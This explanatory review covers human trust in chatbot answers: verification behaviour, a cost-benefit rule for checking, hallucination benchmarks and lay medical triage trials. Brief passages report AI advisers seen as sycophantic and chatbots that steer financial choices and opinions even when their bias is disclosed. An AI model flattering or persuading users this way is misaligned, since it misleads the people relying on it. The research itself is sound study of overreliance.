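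Of the people who had encountered a hallucination, 58% said they recognized it by its poor content. This suggests that the errors people catch are a biased sample of the errors they receive. A user who has caught several clumsy errors may come to expect errors to be clumsy and then miss one that is well written.

After learning about hallucinations, 49% of respondents reported no change in trust, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. The last figure probably overstates how often catching an error causes a large drop, because some respondents lost trust when they saw the survey's example of a hallucination. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their sample may know more about AI than the general public does.

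About 11% of respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70–80% if the answer had to be correct. A chatbot doesn't become less accurate because the answer matters, so this person seems to be describing how sure they need to be before acting. Raising that standard for important questions is sensible, but it doesn't help them tell which answers fall short of it.

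People may also generalize too much from the errors they notice. The University of Kent's *Social Psychology of AI Preconference Full Programme* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people expected an AI's performance to vary less than a human's. When performance changed, for better or worse, they revised their opinion of the AI more than their opinion of a person whose performance had changed equally. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave people the same information about how much each varied.

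This expectation of consistency may help explain why participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues followed GPT-5 more readily after a good record but barely responded to a human adviser's record. It also suits chatbots poorly, because their accuracy depends heavily on the topic. A user who expects consistency might trust a chatbot's advice on drugs because it spells well, or stop using it for spelling after it gets a recipe wrong.

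### How readers judge a confident answer

A language model has information about its own reliability that readers don't normally see. On a multiple-choice question, for example, it assigns a probability to each option. This internal confidence is well calibrated if the model is right on about nine in ten of the questions where it gives its chosen option a 90% probability. Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with readers' judgements in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

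In experiments that UC Irvine (2025) describes, 301 native English speakers in the United States saw a model's answers to sets of 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions ranged from high-school to professional level and covered science, the humanities and other fields.

The team compared the model's internal confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them, and measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference in how well each matches the model's accuracy. Suppose the model gets 70 answers in 100 right, its internal confidence averages 72%, and readers' confidence averages 85%. The model is 2 points too confident and its readers are 15 points too confident. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

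Readers who saw the model's ordinary explanations consistently overestimated its accuracy and couldn't judge from the explanations how likely an answer was to be right. The model's probabilities held some information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey it.

In a further experiment, the team changed the prompts so that the model's wording reflected its internal confidence. A doubtful answer might include "I am not sure the answer is A", and others "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely, and both gaps narrowed, so people can use a warning when the answer contains one. But they were relying on the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader with no other knowledge of the subject can't do this better than the model, and will be misled whenever the model expresses confidence in a wrong answer.

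When the team also varied the length of the explanations, readers were more confident in answers with longer ones, even when those answers were no more accurate. Length may be a reasonable cue between people, since it is hard to talk at length about something you know nothing about, but a language model can easily produce long explanations regardless. GPT-5's longer messages may account for some of its greater influence in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

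Steyvers's participants judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, and they couldn't ask the model follow-up questions. Someone with a real problem might read more carefully, but on a professional-level question she, like the participants, couldn't assess an explanation that assumes knowledge she doesn't have.

### Who checks, and when

Survey estimates of how often people check chatbot answers vary widely. In Pyae's survey, 67% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, while 37% agreed that they generally trust the answers. But Ryser and colleagues cite two much larger industry surveys in which checking was less common. KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly checked. Pyae recruited from technology-oriented online communities,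 so the respondents may be unusually careful, and they may also have given the answer that sounds responsible.

People say they check chatbot output selectively. When Pyae asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% numbers, 48% work-related output and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely verified anything. These priorities are sensible, but a user who has decided to check facts still has to choose which ones. *The Decision to Verify* cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking, which is far more than anyone will look up.

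That experiment recorded what people did instead of asking them about it. Its 199 participants answered six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were right. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited.

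Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of what the chatbot told them, and others never saw a reason to. This seriously weakens checking as a safeguard, because if checking has little to do with the answer, people check right and wrong answers alike, and those who most need to check are the least likely to do it.

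Some of the habitual checkers assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. *The Decision to Verify* treats their checking as underreliance, though someone who checks a right answer and accepts it loses only a little time.

Pyae found almost no link between trust and checking, which seems to conflict with this, but that finding is uncertain. Excluding five people who had given the same rating to every item moved the correlation from .01 to −.12, with a 95% interval from −.28 to .04. This is consistent with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. The browser records are also better evidence of behaviour than one survey question. However, participants in *The Decision to Verify* earned ten pence per question answered, so they had little reason to work hard to answer correctly.

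Checking also didn't always help. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used an ordinary web search did not. One reason may be that search results can mislead too. *The Decision to Verify* cites five earlier experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

A second chatbot may help users less in ordinary use than it appeared to in the experiment. The experimenters had planted the errors, so another chatbot was not especially likely to repeat them. Outside the laboratory, chatbots trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, and a user who sees two of them agree may become more confident in a wrong answer.

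### A warm manner

*The Decision to Verify* also randomly assigned participants to a neutral chatbot or one with a warm conversational style. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot. Because assignment was random, the difference can't be due to friendlier or more trusting people choosing the warm chatbot.

Other evidence on warmth is mixed. *The Decision to Verify* cites one study in which warmth did not increase people's acceptance of chatbots, and another in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Warmth may affect whether people contradict a chatbot more than whether they like it.

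People can notice that a chatbot is being agreeable and still trust it. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants rated the AI advisers as more sycophantic (more given to flattery and agreement) than the human ones, but also as more rational and more trustworthy. The AI advisers also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often, which could explain the favorable ratings.

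### Copying and skipped reading

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied what people do in the minutes before they miss an error. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to help them rank items by importance for survival (on the moon, for instance), summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's replies and measured overreliance by how much of it influenced the finished work.

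A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers then used software to group similar sequences of actions and compared the groups with the number of errors people let through.

People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully at the start, move around the text in small steps and edit what they pasted. Those who missed more tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections at once and keep going back to the chatbot's replies. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot a follow-up question about it, but then accepted the claim anyway.

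This last pattern may be the most important for lay users, because it starts with a justified doubt. These people noticed that something might be wrong, but they took their doubt to the same chatbot. A fluent reply may then reassure them without establishing whether the first answer was correct.

The logs can't establish that copying or skipped reading caused the missed errors, because a person in a hurry will do both and also think less. The researchers probably encouraged haste by choosing time limits that would make participants need the chatbot and by telling them to use it. Participants came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. Still, the results suggest that some overreliance begins before the chatbot has written anything, since someone who hasn't read the article has nothing to compare the summary with.

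### Distrusting AI and following it anyway

Surveys in 2026 found considerable unease about AI. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings that 49% of people in the United States used chatbots but only 16% of adults thought AI would make society better. Young people used AI the most and expected the most harm from it. In a British survey of 2,055 adults that Responsible AI UK (2026) helped run, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) gives privacy and security as the main reasons.

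These figures don't measure whether people believe a chatbot's answers, because a person can think that AI will destroy jobs and also that it is usually right about tax. Dejan's *Invisible AI*, a compilation of survey results, cites a more relevant figure, the Reuters Institute's 2026 finding that 20% of people across 48 markets trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% for news overall. But only 10% got news from a chatbot each week, so many of the others were probably judging something they had rarely used.

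Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether a dislike of AI advice affects what people do with it. Their three experiments, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026, involved more than 1,250 people and real money. According to Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do You Hate Neural Networks?"), participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied some investments and made a provisional decision. After receiving a recommendation from either a human or an AI, assigned at random, they could change the amount they invested.

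Musso and Kappes found that advice from an AI moved people about as much as advice from a human. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive when the advice came from the AI. The researchers suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the recommendation in front of them.

Preferences did have some effect. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports that, across two studies with 716 people in total, those with strong preferences made better use of information from the adviser they preferred. An earlier poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two experiments with the same total, 138 people over 32 rounds of investing and 578 people over 26.

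*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap between preference and behaviour. In three experiments with 1,176 participants, people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's, and were more satisfied with them. Yet most chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. Participants favoured ChatGPT's advice less when they saw how their investments were doing along the way. This may not reflect better judgement, since good advice can lose money over a short period.

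These experiments measured how far people followed the advice, so they can't show whether people were wrong to follow it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a correct answer. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

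The chatbot was just as influential when the experimenters presented it as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest, even though this gave participants a specific reason for suspicion, which is more useful than a general dislike of AI. Political opinions may be similar. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes a Cornell study in which telling people about an AI's bias didn't stop it from shifting their views.

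The evidence is mixed. In the donation experiment, the AI advisers got higher ratings but had no more influence on what people did. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) that found a strong "human superiority effect". The investment results may therefore not apply to every kind of advice.

Distrust probably has more influence on whether people open a chatbot than on what they do with its answer. The British adults who limit their use are acting on distrust, as are the people who choose a human adviser. Musso and Kappes removed that choice by assigning advisers at random. Search engines partly remove it too by showing an AI's answer above the results, where even people who avoid chatbots will read it.

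### Why general distrust is not calibration

The public wariness found in surveys doesn't show that people trust chatbots the right amount, because trust can be too low as well as too high. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right half the time, when it is right 80% of the time, underestimates its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The same person would be far too trusting on the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues chose, which the model almost always got wrong.

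Suppose this person acts on the distrust by ignoring half of the chatbot's answers at random. If 80 out of 100 answers are right, they avoid ten wrong answers and lose 40 right ones, or four right answers for each error avoided. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, they lose 19 right answers for each error avoided, so blanket distrust becomes a worse strategy as chatbots improve. User B, the careful one in the earlier example, rejected 16 wrong answers and only four right ones.

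How much those lost answers matter depends on what the person does instead. Someone who ignores the chatbot may lose only time if they ask a pharmacist, but if they guess, they have given up advice that was right four times in five.

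## When relying without checking is reasonable

Checking a chatbot's answers can help people avoid some wrong ones without rejecting right ones, but it takes time, and nobody checks everything. Someone who accepts answers that are 99% likely to be right on unimportant matters will occasionally be wrong, but is still acting sensibly. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore a fault only if checking it would have been worth the trouble, given what the person could know at the time.

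### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that a check would catch an error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average. Suppose a wrong answer about a tax form would cost someone $200, looking it up would catch four errors in five, and the time needed is worth $5 to them. If the answer is 95% likely to be right, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8, so they should check. If it is 99% likely to be right, the check is worth only $1.60, so they shouldn't. The two sides are equal when p is about 96.9%.

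Lay users often have a low d because they struggle to understand the source they check against. If our taxpayer would catch only one error in five, a check at p = 95% is worth $2, so they should skip it, although an accountant with the same answer should look it up. Lay users checking less than experts therefore doesn't by itself show that they are careless. When more money is at stake, it may be worth paying for a better check. An accountant who charges $50 and catches 95% of errors is well worth hiring when $5,000 is at stake, but not when only $200 is.

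A check can also lead people to drop a right answer, which the rule doesn't account for. If this happens to 3% of right answers, and each one dropped also costs $200, the check's value falls by $5.70, from $8 to $2.30, and it is no longer worth the $5 it costs.

The pilots in the earlier experiment who shut down an engine after a false fire alert could have checked other fire indicators in seconds. The stakes were very high, so under any plausible assumptions they should have checked.

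The puzzle-solvers are harder to fault for not checking. In the third study by Shaw and Nave, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Suppose one of them thought the chatbot was right half the time and could catch 64% of its errors by solving the puzzle, which is about how often people with pay and feedback solved one alone. Leaving aside the small lottery prize, solving each puzzle would add about six cents to that person's expected earnings. At a minute per puzzle, that is less than $4 an hour. Participants in the other studies stood to gain no money from correct answers, so their readiness to accept the chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how they would treat advice about their own health or savings.

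### Checking less than is optimal

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar point about machine operators in 2000. They argued that operators are complacent only if they look at an instrument less often than is optimal, given how often it fails and what else needs their attention. A missed fault doesn't prove complacency, because even an operator who divides their attention optimally will be looking elsewhere when some faults occur.

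*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of standard to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned penalties to how participants divided their attention. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty for their monitoring than the ideal strategy would, but they became more efficient, which doesn't fit the usual view that reliable machines make people complacent. The best strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the rule above. What counts as optimal depends on which penalties the modeller includes.

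Guo and colleagues also judge people against an ideal reasoner, but theirs gets information without spending time or effort, so the framework has no equivalent of c. It still gives an upper limit on the value of checking. For users A and B, choosing perfectly added 20 right answers in 100, so a perfect check was worth at most 0.2 × L per question. The checking rule gives the same result when d is 1.

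Under the usual definition, accepting a wrong answer is overreliance even when the person's own judgement was no better than the AI's. Guo and colleagues instead measure the payoff a person loses, so choosing between two equally poor guesses adds almost nothing to the measured loss.

They reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was consistently better at this than they were. The participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI, and even an ideal reasoner would have gained very little by choosing when to follow it.

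In another study, the AI was about as accurate as the participants on questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal reasoner would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the gap between them and the ideal reasoner came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

### Overreliance without net harm

Overreliance can also be common among people who are better off with a chatbot than without one. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, people got 45.8% of the puzzles right without a chatbot, 71.0% with one when its answer was right, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. If people behave the same way whatever share r of the chatbot's answers is right, their accuracy with access is 31.5 + 39.5r per cent. They then do better with the chatbot than without it when more than about 36% of its answers are right.

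If a chatbot were right 90% of the time (r = 0.9), Shaw and Nave's figures imply that over 100 questions, people with access would make about 22.7 fewer errors on the 90 it gets right and 1.4 more on the ten it gets wrong. Access would do net harm only if a new error were more than about 16 times as harmful as a prevented one. Shaw and Nave don't make this calculation, and their chatbot was right only about half the time.

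The same arithmetic works for Study 3, and for an extreme case in which people adopt every answer the chatbot gives.

| | Right without chatbot | Break-even r | Errors prevented per 100 at r = 0.9 | New errors per 100 at r = 0.9 | Cost ratio at which access does net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 0.36 | 22.7 | 1.4 | 16 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 0.31 | 23.5 | 1.2 | 20 |
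| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 0.53 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 8 |
| Study 1, if people adopted every answer | 45.8% | 0.46 | 48.8 | 4.6 | 11 |

The least realistic assumption is that people's behaviour stays fixed. They would probably open a better chatbot more often and question it less, as students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues after seeing an assistant's perfect record. But even if people adopted every answer, as in the last row, the break-even point would rise only from 0.36 to 0.46, because they would also adopt all the right answers. The break-even point changes more in Study 3, where people with pay and feedback did better on their own and so had more to lose from a wrong chatbot and less to gain from a right one.

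The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful, though a wrong drug dose can easily do more than 16 times the damage of a wrong film date. But a chatbot that answers questions about doses also prevents some errors about doses, so the errors it introduces should be compared with the ones it prevents. Access does net harm on this ground only if the new errors are much worse. That could happen if people without a chatbot tend to err towards caution, for instance by taking no tablet at all, and the chatbot's errors encourage them to act.

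Chatbot errors also cluster on certain questions, contrary to the assumption that they fall evenly. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 98% of the time on 88 questions in 100 and only 31% of the time on the other 12. On those 12 it would be below the Study 1 break-even point, and access would make people worse off. How much worse depends on what they already knew. If they would have got only one in ten of those questions right on their own, wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used were more damaging, because people knew some of the answers and the model answered almost none correctly.

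Finally, the alternative to the chatbot in these experiments was unaided thought, but in ordinary use it might be a pharmacist. Someone who adopts every answer gains from a chatbot only if it is right more often than the alternative they would have used. Here r has to be the share of right answers that users actually get. That may be well below the model's test score, so a model that is accurate on its own may not help its users. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw warns that the puzzles are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

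### Can users know how often a chatbot is wrong?

A user needs some idea of p to apply the checking rule. Published measurements suggest this is hard to get because models differ widely and change quickly.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models guess when they don't know. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the test questions are short and factual, cover six fields including health and law, and are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The models can't search the web, and they are told that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong.

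The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly, or declined. Because this leaves out the questions it got fully right, the rate is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

On this measure, leading models in autumn 2026 differed about fifteenfold. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. The rate can also vary with a model's effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort, but 11% at high effort according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

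A model with a high rate can still make few errors if it knows a lot. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right and had a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it got about 12% wrong. The table compares it with an imaginary model that knows less but rarely guesses.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
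| Declined or partly right | 9 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 87% | 96% |

The last row is the closest to p, because a user already has an answer when deciding whether to check it. The cautious model's answers deserve more trust, but it doesn't give a full answer nearly half the time. None of these percentages applies directly to everyday use, where questions are mostly easier and chatbots can often look things up.

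Users also cannot safely carry over what they learned from an older model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. General ability is also a poor guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues tested models from 2025 and found that larger ones knew more but did not consistently guess less. No model was the most reliable in all six fields. For example, Grok 4 came first in health and Claude 4.1 Opus in law.

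A rough idea of p is often enough. In the tax form example, where $200 is at stake, misjudging the chatbot's accuracy by a few percentage points isn't a serious mistake in either direction. Someone who thinks the chatbot is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 95%, skips a $5 check that would have saved $8 on average, and so loses $3. Someone who makes the opposite mistake spends $5 on a check that saves $1.60 on average, and so loses $3.40.

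When the stakes are much higher or lower, p hardly matters. If a wrong answer would cost $20,000, a check is worth $160 even at p = 99%. If it would cost $5, a check isn't worth making even at p = 50%. People who check important answers and don't check trivial ones will therefore come close to following the rule without knowing much about chatbots. Most people in Pyae's survey said they did roughly this, verifying facts and numbers more often than creative ideas.

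A rule based on stakes also suits people who are short of time. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people have limited time and mental capacity, and may accept an answer unchecked when a task demands more than they can handle. If people can check only a few answers a day, they should check those where L is largest.

But lay users can misjudge both the chatbot and the stakes. The woman who asked about ibuprofen may think that a wrong answer would, at worst, leave her back sore. Unless she knows that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, she has no reason to treat her question as important. Not checking would be reasonable given what she believes, but it would still be a bad decision. A chatbot that told her about the risk would help her even if it couldn't tell her how reliable its answer was.

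### When errors become rare

As chatbots improve and their errors become rarer, people may get worse at catching those that remain. Research on vigilance supports this worry. *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* (Rich, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) notes that semi-automated systems, such as those in rail and air traffic control, require people to stay attentive for long periods while rarely having to respond. In such work, people tend to miss more of the rare signals as time passes.

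Rarity itself also makes things easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a target object, much as baggage screeners do. They missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Yet the number of misses fell. In 1,000 images, the first group would miss about 35 of 500 targets, and the second about three of ten. The same applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch half of the errors, so five in every 100 answers mislead them. If the error rate falls to 2%, at most two answers in 100 can mislead them, even if they stop checking. Reduced alertness can outweigh an improvement only when the improvement is small. For example, if the error rate fell only to 6% and users stopped catching errors, six answers in 100 would mislead them.

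The comparison with vigilance tasks is also imperfect. A chatbot user isn't watching a screen for hours, and can choose to check an answer because it matters. But making targets in an image rarer doesn't make each one harder to see, while the errors that remain in a better chatbot may be the more plausible ones. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people who hand over their thinking for long enough may lose the skill to judge answers, which would lower d over time. The rule also leaves out the practice that people get from each check.

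A bigger risk may be that people start asking a reliable chatbot more questions, and more important ones. Someone who used to ask 100 questions of a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time, and caught half of the errors, acted on five wrong answers. If they now ask 500 questions of one that is wrong 2% of the time, and catch none of the errors, they act on ten. They also get 490 right answers, so whether they are worse off depends on where they would otherwise have taken the extra 400 questions.

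## Whether access to chatbots improves health decisions

Whether people gain from asking a chatbot depends on what source they would use without one. Health is a good test case because most proposals to restrict chatbots cite medical advice, and because researchers have run two large trials in which lay people got either a chatbot or the kind of source they would otherwise use.

### A trial with ten medical scenarios

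In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to act out one or two medical scenarios each. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

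The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which means that a little under half of them did so.

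The groups did not differ reliably in choosing a course of action. People chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. This result matters more to a patient than the one on naming conditions, since someone who goes to hospital in time will benefit even if they had the wrong disease in mind. Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That is true of naming conditions, but the trial detected no difference in choosing what to do next.

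### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows where the right answers dropped out.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The person listed a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

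The first loss happened because the models often lacked information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the person's first message gave only part of what the model needed. Seven of these people mentioned more symptoms later, but nine never did. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. Someone without medical training can't easily tell which details matter, so although the woman with the bad back told the chatbot about her blood pressure tablet, another patient might see no connection and leave it out.

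The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that the advice depended on small differences in wording.

The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. The figures in the table imply that people listed no relevant condition after at least 47% of the conversations that mentioned one. For GPT-4o, this underreliance accounted for a loss of at least 31 percentage points, slightly more than the 29 points lost in the conversation itself.

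People were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Little of this looks like the cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave described. Their puzzles included all the necessary information, and the chatbot gave one answer to each. Here, the chatbot knew only some of the symptoms and offered a short list of mostly wrong suggestions, so the user had to pick out the right ones. A few people seemed to trust it too readily, including one who explained a choice with "the AI seemed pretty confident". But trusting the chatbot less would not have led users to report the missing symptoms, and it might have led them to ignore even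 more of the right suggestions.

A developer who tests without people could easily miss these failures. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their scores on each scenario did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants had no symptoms and were each paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to read the answer carefully. The control group worked under the same conditions, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute scores.

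### Trials with newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and by the end of 2026 all three models they tested were several generations out of date. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or whether the gap between the model's performance and the user's would widen. Their trial is good evidence that a model's medical knowledge may not reach the person using it, but we can't infer much from it about how people do with a current chatbot.

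A larger Chinese trial used somewhat newer models. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, researchers enrolled 6,360 adults and gave each person one of 48 short medical cases. Participants first guessed up to three causes and chose how soon to seek care. They then used the tool they had been assigned, either DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again. Because everyone answered both before and after using a tool, the trial can show how often people in each group switched from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse.

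The trial finished in July 2025, but the registry lists no results. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes from the search group and people who finished in under six minutes from the DeepSeek group. If people who rush do worse, the stricter cut-off could make DeepSeek look better than it is.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, bears on the problem of missing symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini, assigned at random. One let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All four were more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average. It made no reliable difference whether the chatbot worked through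 standard medical questions or chose its own. Much of the first loss in the Oxford trial may therefore be avoidable by changing how the chatbot behaves.

The researchers also gave doctors the same conversations, and the chatbot's lists were more accurate than the doctors'. But the doctors couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, and a list counted as correct if any of its five diagnoses matched the one the patient later reported. The study measured the chatbot's output, not how people used it. People given five possible diagnoses still have to choose among them, which the Oxford participants did badly. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether access helped.

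Google has also tried a chatbot in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to up to six. Even with no stops in 98 conversations, the true share that would need stopping could be as high as about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, Google's parent company paid for it, and it too had no comparison group.

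Most of the evidence on newer models is therefore about the models, not their users. As of December 2026, the Oxford trial is still the best published comparison of chatbots with what people would otherwise use, and the models it tested are two years out of date.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they found that in about half of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

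The team wrote 60 patient descriptions and submitted each in 16 variants that differed in the patient's race, sex, and details such as whether the patient had trouble getting care. In each prompt, they told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, ask no questions, explain its answer in at most 150 words, and choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

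In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), the chatbot under-triaged the patient by choosing C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But all 64 responses came from just two scenarios, as Ramaswamy and colleagues show in their supplementary tables. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. A peer reviewer pointed out that the variants of each scenario rarely changed the answer, so the test was effectively much smaller than 960 responses.

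After review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses to these right. Across all six emergencies, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither this rate nor the 52% for the original two emergencies is an estimate of how often it would fail real users, because the researchers chose the emergencies and users will have a different mix.

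The kinds of cases ChatGPT Health got wrong may be more informative than its error rate. It recognised emergencies with unmistakable signs but did badly on the asthma attack, where the danger was in how the illness was developing. People may call an ambulance for a stroke without asking a chatbot, so they probably need its help most with the less obvious cases.

It also often erred in the other direction, recommending a doctor's visit in 64.8% of responses about minor complaints such as a viral sore throat, and in 95.3% when the prompt included no test results or examination findings. Its stated confidence was little help in spotting errors, since it averaged 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong.

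Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera reply in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) that the exam format produced the failures. They wrote 17 scenarios, including the two disputed emergencies, and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested the models first with the letters and other rules of the exam, and then with the kind of message a patient might type, letting the models answer freely. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

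They then isolated the effect of the letters by presenting the same asthma case 25 times in each format. With the letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models correctly recommended it every time in both formats. For three of the five models, the letter poorly predicted the advice a real user would have read.

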